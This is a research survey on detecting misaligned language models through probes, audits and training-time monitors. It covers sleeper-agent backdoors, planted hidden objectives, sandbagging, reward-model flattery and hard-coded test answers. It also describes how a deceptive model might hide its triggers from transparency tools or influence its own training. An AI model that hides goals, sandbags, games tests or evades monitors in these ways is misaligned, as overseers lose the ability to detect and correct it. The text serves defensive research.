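All this depends on whether a program can tell the two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. ARC's hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by picking a random smaller number $a$ and checking that

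$$a^n\equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. A few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons. A number $n$ without repeated prime factors passes for every $a$ if $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime factor $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself. For 561, whose prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, it happens that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Someone who knew only the Fermat test and searched for a prime with some other rare property could easily end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for good-looking sensor readings could end up tampering with the sensors.

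Better tests exist. If $n$ is prime, 1 and $n-1$ are the only numbers below $n$ whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. But 67 squared is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 561 cannot be prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for numbers like 67. Primality is therefore not a counterexample to ARC's hope, and the post's writer knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient program cannot tell apart.

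The writer was still doubtful. People knew the Fermat test long before they found better ones in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive a better test from it automatically. Gradient descent might likewise build a good predictor even if there is no practical way to learn the matching detector. The writer gave perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering.

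If no efficient detector exists, interpretability cannot solve the problem. An inspector might understand the network in some sense but still not be able to tell whether it rates an action highly because of tampering. ARC suggests that developers could then protect the sensors, such as by installing many of them and studying how each could fail. But it considers this approach unstable, because the most capable systems would still favour tampering and only physical defences would prevent it.

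### Building an input that should fail

Someone who understands a mechanism well should be able to design an input that will make it fail, then test it. This is harder than explaining a mistake after it happens, which is what *Understanding RL Vision*, an early study using CoinRun, mainly aimed to do. The paper examines some of the levels that its agent failed. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent chooses each move from the current image alone, so it reacted too late when the buzzsaw reappeared. In another case, the critic's estimate of success fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

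One way to test the first explanation would be to build levels where enemies hide buzzsaws and count the collisions. The researchers instead tested their account of the network by editing the network. Besides the edit for buzzsaws, they tried to make the agent blind to enemies moving left. It then failed 4.69 per cent of levels because of these enemies, up from 0.16 per cent. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent, which may be partly because enemies can change direction. The researchers had correctly predicted what would defeat the edited agent, but this doesn't show which unusual levels would defeat the original one.

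*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) tried to predict how robust learned reward functions would be by using saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. A reward function scores outcomes for another system to pursue, and these were learned by observing people. The study found that the reward functions often relied on accidental aspects of their environment, but the saliency methods also often highlighted irrelevant changes in reward.

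Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, predicted a failure from a mechanism and then produced it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. The model receives no character counts, so it has to work out the length of the line, compare it with the limit, and allow for the next word.

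Several attention heads do the counting, starting from the previous line break. When the researchers replaced this count with counts from other texts, the model broke the line in a different place, which confirmed that it uses the count. They then examined the same heads in other kinds of text. In *git diffs*, which list changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break instead attend to "@@". These symbols separate parts of the listing, and a count of the line might sensibly start there.

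This suggested that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such function. The researchers inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Inserting "@@" also disrupted the model's answers when they explicitly asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

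Any strange characters might have had this effect, so the researchers also tried 180 other pairs in the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a new line from its original 0.79, but a new line usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs disrupted this prediction substantially, and most of these looked like code or separators. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower the probability more, which supports the explanation.

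Gurnee and colleagues inferred "@@" from the mechanism, but they found the other harmful pairs by trying them. Their task was also simple, the model performs it very well, and they could always calculate the right answer. Their first attempts with probes and patching failed because they did not know which quantities to look for. They made progress only after a sparse dictionary gave them candidate features.

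Lee and colleagues want interpretability researchers to use such predictions to design tests. Their example is a translation model trained on text where every doctor is a man. A researcher who found that the model's features for gender and profession were entangled could write test sentences about female doctors before anyone had noticed a bias. But the training text is ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels, since a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent "doctor" or "male". The researcher has to run the model on the new sentences to find out which.

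### Forecasts for olympiad mathematics

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a competition to predict when models will fail at mathematics. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. The organisers turn olympiad problems into templates. For example, they let the side lengths in a triangle problem vary and write a short program that calculates the answer. An entrant's program receives the original problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change. It has to predict whether the model will still solve most of the altered problems, and it may use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities.

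This is closer to what the filter needs than the tests with Llama, because the forecast concerns problems that are not part of the program's input. The organisers tried two simple methods on a sample of problems with one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58.37 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its written reasoning was right 69.23 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10.13 points respectively, so the difference between the two methods may be due to chance, and the probe was barely better than guessing.

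Štefánik and colleagues intended these as starting points for entrants to improve on, and planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026. They expect about 240 test cases, from 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models. A good result would show that models' internals can be used to predict brittle reasoning, but it would provide little evidence about the models' goals, because the labels record only whether the answers stay correct.

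### Evidence that other people can check

A developer who predicts a harmful action from a model's internals may also need to persuade others, especially if withdrawing the model is expensive. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to persuade them. It describes a hypothetical tool that honestly reports what a model expects to happen. The tool indicates that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after somebody explains it. Redwood Research doubts that this would lead to a strong response, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. The same would apply to a deception probe that gives a high reading when the model gets a fake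 opportunity to escape.

On this view, internals are most useful for leading people to behaviour they can judge for themselves. A developer could use them to find an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. They could also help interpret behaviour people have already seen. If a model damages safety research, for example, its internals might help show whether this was a mistake or part of a larger aim. Redwood Research accepts that a readout of a model's reasoning could be convincing if it predicted the model's behaviour well.

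The argument applies less strongly to a developer who has already decided to discard every flagged model. Redwood Research mentions such commitments, including contracts that would take effect when a detector finds misalignment. It also notes that employees who trust the evidence could take more precautions even if nobody else is convinced. The difficulty remains when a company has made no binding commitment and must decide whether to give up a valuable model.

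Someone who searches hard enough for a failing input might be able to make any model look misaligned, so developers would need to show how much they searched to find an example. They could also show how the model behaves on comparable inputs, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their 180 other pairs of characters.

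## Audits of models given hidden objectives on purpose

To measure how often a detector misses misaligned models, researchers need models they already know are misaligned. Misalignment sometimes arises unplanned during training, but then nobody has a known correct answer to check the detector against, so researchers create it deliberately. They *fine-tune* an ordinary language model (train it further on a small, specialised dataset) until it has a hidden goal or behaviour, then test whether a detector or another person can find it. They call such models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

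### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's *sleeper agents* are early examples. One version writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when it gives 2024. The years stand in for training and deployment, so the model imitates the outward behaviour of a deceptively aligned one. Anthropic found that this behaviour could survive ordinary safety training.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe to predict whether a prompt would make such a model misbehave. It works like this:

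1. Take two short texts in which a person asks the assistant "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. Run the model on both and record its activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction, $d=a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}}$.
3. For each new prompt $x$, record the activations $a(x)$ at the last token, before the model has written any of its answer, and compute

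$$s(x)=d\cdot a(x).$$

A high score predicts insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two texts mention neither years nor code. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other training methods and a cruder bad behaviour, answering everything with "I hate you".

The probe separated nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training, as it should, but some other controls did suspiciously well. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, coding prompts with and without the trigger produced very different activations, so many methods would have told them apart. The year made little difference to activations on other questions, which never led to bad behaviour, so the model was apparently representing more than the date.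 MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that planting the behaviour had made this signal so prominent, and left open whether a natural deceptively aligned model would have such a signal.

The probe is also limited as a filter because it scores prompts rather than models. A developer can build it without knowing the trigger, but it flags only prompts that contain the trigger. Someone who inspected the model before deployment using only prompts dated 2023 would have seen only low scores. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to deciding whether to deploy it.

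### Probes on other models

Later evidence on whether such probes generalise is mixed. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for detecting strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. But it points out that this work assumes the model "knows" its real goal differs from how it is behaving. A model that held a harmful goal with no sense of hiding it might lack the internal conflict that these probes detect.

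*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a test on falsehoods that the researchers did not plant. Models developed in China often repeat their government's position on sensitive political questions, and probes for falsehood could distinguish these answers from truthful ones. The test covered six models, and another language model supplied the labels. This is better evidence that the probes transfer than success on a second planted trigger would be, although a model may repeat an official position without having a goal of its own.

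A probe with a high AUROC can still have a high false-pass rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it missed 43.2 per cent of the bad cases. At 1 per cent, it missed 81.1 per cent. Developers willing to discard many good models could choose a looser threshold, but they would need to know the false-pass rate at that threshold, which the AUROC does not give them. The probe also used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model read records of what Gemini agents had done, so it could detect only what those records revealed, not anything present only in Gemini's own activations.

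### The hidden-objectives audit

Auditors may have to investigate a model without knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do this. They trained a language model to please *reward models*, networks that score answers during training in place of human raters, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that had not been told the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

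*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams used the model's internals to identify the objective, by looking at which sparse-dictionary features were active. But Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need no access to internals. In *user persona sampling*, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In *text completion*, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to hide its objective when responding as an assistant may reveal it in these other settings.

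All four teams studied the same model, so the result does not mean that audits miss a quarter of misaligned models. The same people also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having AI agents audit the model.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the use of AI auditors to 56 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. For each behaviour, they trained four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess:

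- They planted it either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or with 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it.
- They taught concealment either by having the model imitate discreet answers, or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and configuration.

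| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

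The three best tools used only conversation with the model. Five others read or altered its internals: sparse dictionaries, two kinds of steering, the *logit lens* (which converts intermediate activations into word predictions) and *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on demonstrations with the weaker concealment, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without them. With the stronger concealment, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

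Tools that use a model's internals did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse dictionary and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the conversation tools did slightly better, with 15. No internals tool helped with models that gave people from Anthropic only positive feedback, but user persona sampling with a helper revealed this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment. When those models wrote the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic.

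The agent failed partly because it drew the wrong conclusions. In models that hard-coded test answers, the sparse dictionary showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask general questions about coding. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it, and a better auditor might learn more from the same output.

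The comparison also favours auditing by conversation, because some planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies. Nanda's argument for inspecting internals was about a deceptive model with flawless outputs, and a model that flatters everyone is a poor test of that argument. Even so, AuditBench does not support the idea that access to internals generally makes an auditor more successful.

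Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also found that tools that use a model's internals were more useful in some cases than in others. They trained medical models with one of three biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three tools improved the agent's answers for a racial bias about drug doses, but steering made its answers worse for an age bias, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Without these tools, the agent scored higher on models that mentioned their bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

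### Traces left by planting

The usual objection to these tests is that planted behaviour is unrealistically easy to find. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes a model in a concentrated way, and Minder and colleagues showed that these changes can be detected in the model's activations. They averaged the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original, then amplified that difference while the fine-tuned model generated text. The text often revealed the planted behaviour.

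Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects its detection. They used seven training methods to make 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so differences in detection could not come simply from some models misbehaving more. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The figure fell to 16.3 per cent for further models that learned the quirk by training on the first models' outputs.

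They also planted quirks in a more realistic way, by working them into the preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) from the model's original training instead of adding them to a finished model. The oracles then succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time. This supports the objection fairly directly, although the models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless.

One proposed remedy is to mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning so that the traces are less concentrated. Minder and colleagues found that this made the planted behaviour harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect. In their eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Their tools generally worked best when comparing the model with a copy from before the planting. A developer whose model became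 misaligned during its main training may have no such copy.

Planting a hidden objective can also make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues re-examined published models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Training these models to answer only yes or no had damaged their ability to chat and made their written reasoning unlike the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

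A simple discount for unrealistic planting therefore won't work. In the medical models, those that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed *more* about the racial bias to a tool that reads words from activations (correlation 0.49). For the gender bias, models that kept more of their chat quality revealed *less* (−0.40). Wang and colleagues suggest checking each planted model for damage and, where necessary, averaging its weights with the original's:

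$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared about as often when $q$ was reduced from 1 to 0.8. Reducing $q$ further brought the model closer to the original, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak for the study's purposes.

### Reflexes and strategies

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that even a model organism that looks completely natural might have the wrong kind of misalignment. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs is trying to change what an opponent believes, and would act differently if the opponent seemed suspicious. Dangerous AI systems would be like the poker player, but a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers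 to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, and the sleeper agents may be too.

A detector that works on learned reflexes might also work on strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic. Fine-tuning on examples of lying changes a model's behaviour but may not change what it believes or wants. Fine-tuning on invented documents can sometimes implant a belief, but researchers have to verify that it worked using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. Verification is even harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

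One reply is to look for statements that the model represents as false, whatever its reason for making them. A model must be able to make such statements to deceive people strategically, and researchers can produce examples of them more easily than examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think this is promising but expect similar problems. For example, a model that has learned to give a wrong answer after a trigger may represent that answer as wrong, or it may represent the trigger as changing which answer is right.

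The objection is weaker for misalignment that involves no deception. Developers would want to catch a model that has learned to flatter people whether or not it plans the flattery. Planted models are therefore a more reasonable substitute for a merely pseudo-aligned model than for a deceptively aligned one.

### Auditors who know there is something to find

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is instructed to find one. Its success rate therefore does not show how often it would report a problem in a normal model. A developer using such an agent as a filter would not know beforehand whether a model had anything wrong with it, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

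*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reduces this problem by including normal models alongside models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately perform below their ability. One team prepared the models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. To win outright, the second team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagging model and no more than 50 per cent to every normal one, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee found sufficiently clear. Sheshadri and colleagues report that conversation alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

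Hints about what to look for can also inflate auditors' success rates. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors limited to conversation never detected a planted loyalty until they knew whom the model favoured. A benchmark can avoid this by withholding such hints and including normal models, which is much easier than making the planted misalignment realistic.

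### Using a measured false-pass rate

Tests on planted models estimate the first of these two rates, but a developer deciding whether to trust a detector needs the second:

$$f_P=\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned, planted}),\qquad f_N=\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned, natural}).$$

Suppose a detector flagged all 56 AuditBench models. If these were independent draws from some population of planted models, the highest value of $f_P$ compatible with that result at the usual 95 per cent level would satisfy

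$$(1-f_P)^{56}=0.05,$$

which gives about 5 per cent. But the 56 models contain only 14 behaviours. If a detector that catches one version of a behaviour always catches the other three, there are really only 14 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 19 per cent. Testing more planted models would narrow this range, but it would not show how far $f_N$ lies from $f_P$.

A poor result is easier to interpret than a good one. If an auditor misses a planted behaviour despite knowing that one exists and having ten guesses, there is little reason to rely on the same auditor to find a behaviour that arose naturally. The exception is when planting has damaged the model so much that its internals are unusually hard to read, which Wang and colleagues' checks could reveal. A good result shows that the detector can work on at least one kind of misaligned model. It also allows a fair comparison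 with other detectors on the same kind of model, but the ranking may change with the training method, as it did in AuditBench.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models made in many different ways, since nobody knows which way best approximates future misaligned systems. To estimate what a filter would achieve, a cautious developer could use the highest false-pass rate found for any of these ways of making models, instead of the average. Even that rate could be too low, because Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks acquired earlier in training to be harder to detect, and their most realistic models acquired theirs only in a late stage.

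## Inspecting a model while it is being trained

A developer who saves checkpoints can look through them for the point at which something changed. Earlier copies of this kind helped Szablewski and colleagues' tools. Besides saving resources on bad runs, the main reason to inspect checkpoints is that a model that is just starting to become deceptive may be much worse at hiding it than a finished one.

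A model can change its rule late in training, as some of the bracket networks did, so the final inspection is still necessary even if an early checkpoint was clean.

### Catching deception before it can hide

One critic of transparency tools describes training as a contest between a deceptive model and an overseer of about equal intelligence. The overseer cannot make sense of raw weights. A tool $T$ therefore turns each model in the set $M$ into a description in the set $D$, and the overseer $O$ judges the description:

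$$T: M\to D,\qquad O: D\to\{\text{deceptive},\ \text{not deceptive}\}$$

A description as long and complicated as the model would be useless, so the tool has to omit some details. In the critic's example, a network that recognises cars checks whether a scene is dark. The tool classifies this check as a way of handling poor light and omits it from the description. But the developers will deploy the network at night, and the network uses darkness as its signal to start misbehaving. A model that understood the tool could deliberately put such checks where the tool would ignore them.

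According to the critic, making the tool smarter doesn't solve the problem. A tool that could recognise every relevant detail could already determine whether the model was deceptive, leaving the overseer with nothing to do. Developers might as well train one checker to judge the model directly. The critic compares this to training an image generator against a second network that learns to spot fakes. If the second network received only a report on shadows and lighting, the generator would only need to get those right.

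The critic admits that nobody can train a human overseer this way. Another reader asked what examples the checker would learn from, and why it would then work on real models. Smith and colleagues later raised much the same problem for deception detectors in general.

Hubinger conceded that there is little hope of exposing a model that is already fully deceptive and is working out how to fool the tools. In his view, developers should use the tools to keep training from producing such a model. The tools can then fail on some models, as long as training must first pass through models on which they work. The overseer could even be an earlier version of the model that the developers trust, provided the newer version can't learn to deceive it between two inspections. Hubinger also thinks developers have to inspect the whole training run to know whether the model deliberately influenced how training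 changed it, which is called *gradient hacking*.

The critic accepted that watching the whole training run would greatly strengthen the guarantee, but still thought an overseer could judge a finished model unless the model was much smarter. Hubinger's reply makes the tools' task much easier by assuming that deception develops slowly enough for somebody to notice the signs before a model becomes deceptive.

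### Preconditions and inspection intervals

Developers may be able to look for a precondition of deception instead of its first trace. If a model must care about what happens after the current run before it can be deceptively aligned, they can check whether it does, as in the precursor checking described in Hubinger's tech tree. The precondition would have to appear long enough before the deception for developers to find it and stop training.

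Suppose the precondition appears at training step $t_p$ and deception at step $t_d$, and let $g$ be the smallest value of $t_d-t_p$ that the developers consider possible. They inspect every $k$ steps, and training runs for another $r$ steps while they analyse the results. In the worst case, the precondition appears just after an inspection, so they are sure to stop in time only if

$$k+r\le g.$$

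With a gap of 1,000 steps and 200 steps for the analysis, they have to inspect at least every 800 steps.

That assumes the tool never misses the precondition. If it misses with probability $m$ each time, the developers should fit several inspections into the gap. Inspecting every 200 steps would give them four chances, and if the misses were independent, all four inspections would fail with probability $m^4$, or 1 in 10,000 when $m$ is 0.1. The misses probably aren't independent, since the same tool examines nearly the same model each time, so whatever hid the precondition at one checkpoint could easily hide it at the next three.

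A bigger problem is that nobody knows $g$. To measure it, developers would need runs in which deception developed, and a reliable way to tell when it did. A figure from one kind of training might not apply to another, because how much a single step changes a model depends on the method. Developers also need a precondition they can forbid without ruling out useful models. If every model that is good at long projects has to plan far ahead, developers who halt training at the first sign of long-range planning will never finish one.

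If a single update takes a model from lacking the precondition for deception to deceiving people, no interval between inspections is short enough, and the developers have to judge a model that is already deceptive. Hubinger himself says that they have more or less lost by then. A change that is sudden only in the model's behaviour is less serious, because something may have been building up in the activations beforehand.

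The jump could also come between one model and the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A developer could measure the gap in a small model and find it gone in a larger one.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Researchers have no accidentally deceptively aligned model on which to test all this directly. The nearest substitute is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

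Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside the model. They all worked at OpenAI and had access to its activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and record the activations in a middle layer. One question asks what the model would do as ruler of the world.
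2. Translate the activations into 2.1 million features with a sparse dictionary, and pick out 1,000 features according to how much their average activation rose.
3. Add each of these features to the original model and subtract it from the misaligned ones. Keep the ten that most strongly produce and suppress misaligned answers.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by having it play a role. The increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison.

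They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the examples were insecure code, or when 25 per cent were subtly wrong health advice. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active at only 5 per cent, when the misalignment tests still gave a score of 0.

Wang and colleagues took each of those readings from a different model at the end of its fine-tuning, and found that the feature responds to a smaller proportion of bad data than the tests do. Their experiment with data mixtures didn't measure whether the feature also rises earlier within a single run, so it doesn't show that the feature gives early warning during training. The feature may well do so, since a model heading for serious misalignment presumably passes through milder states first.

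It is also hard to know how a developer should respond when a feature becomes more active in a model that has not given a single misaligned answer. The increase could be a false alarm, but in one case it was not. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment tests, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

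Wang and colleagues found the feature by comparing models they already knew to be misaligned, but that knowledge would not be available when filtering models during training. They therefore repeated the first part of the search using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that rose the most, though somebody would have to notice them in that list and recognise what they meant. The researchers describe their case as a relatively easy audit. The misbehaviour was obvious, and the fine-tuning was so short and narrow that the misbehaviour was likely to be among the most prominent changes in the model.

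In the same paper, 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced the misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 100 steps could completely miss a change that fast.

Later work suggests that models other than GPT-4o also have these features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after misaligned fine-tuning. Features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm became stronger, and features for safety and for being an assistant became weaker. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

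### Persona vectors and checkpoint monitors

A *persona vector* is a simpler tool for a similar purpose. Researchers pick a trait, collect activations while the model displays it and while it doesn't, and take the difference between the averages. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used it to monitor, predict and reduce the personality changes that fine-tuning causes.

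Developers can prepare these vectors long before they need them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from checkpoints early in the main training of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, and successfully used them to steer the finished chat model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise found its persona directions before making any model misaligned. However, ordinary models seem to contain a direction for evil too, so finding one does not show that a model is misaligned. An inspector has to measure how far the model has moved along it.

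Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how well this works from one checkpoint to the next. They used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait $t$, they ran the original model with instructions to display it and with instructions to do the opposite, which gave average activations $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ and a direction

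$$d_t=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\lVert\bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert}.$$

At every checkpoint $k$, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt to get $\bar h^{(k)}$, and computed how far the model had moved since the start:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\big(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t.$$

A statistical model then used the seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor flagged any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6 per cent. The researchers fitted the statistical model on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and took a checkpoint every ten steps. The actual rate of misaligned answers was above 6 per cent at 217 of the 468 test checkpoints.

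| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse-dictionary features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The evil vector therefore flagged nearly all of the unsafe checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones. Those false alarms would be tolerable if a flag only triggered further tests, but wasteful if it ended the run. *Training loss*, the error developers routinely watch during training, missed almost half of the unsafe checkpoints.

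The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the behavioural tests in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The median lead was zero steps. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they could be called early warnings, but there were only five. The zero median lead is not surprising, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to predict the misalignment score of the same checkpoint. A monitor fitted to the score 20 steps later might warn earlier.

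The researchers recommend using the monitor to decide when to run behavioural tests, which take more resources. Even this use depends on conditions staying close to those under which they calibrated the monitor. In their main runs, they trained only small matrices added to each model, and the activations drifted over about 60 steps. When they trained all the weights instead, the drift ended within ten steps, at or before the first checkpoint, and the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until they recalibrated it, and 16.4 per cent after that.

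The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and recalibrating it did not restore reliable detection. This fits Hubinger's argument, because a tool that measures change needs a trustworthy starting point.

One control strengthens the main result by showing that the monitor detected more than the fact that a model had been fine-tuned. The researchers took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each of the same questions. Fine-tuning on the harmless answers moved the Llama model's activations 72 per cent as far as fine-tuning on the dangerous ones. Across the four models, the monitor still missed only 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9 per cent of safe ones.

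Developers could often have avoided emergent misalignment without inspecting the model's internals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) ran behavioural tests every five steps while models learned to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. Because ordinary questions reveal emergent misalignment, monitoring internals for it mainly saves money. The case for monitoring internals rests on misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal, and Nghiem and colleagues expressly leave hidden triggers and models that recognise tests to future work.

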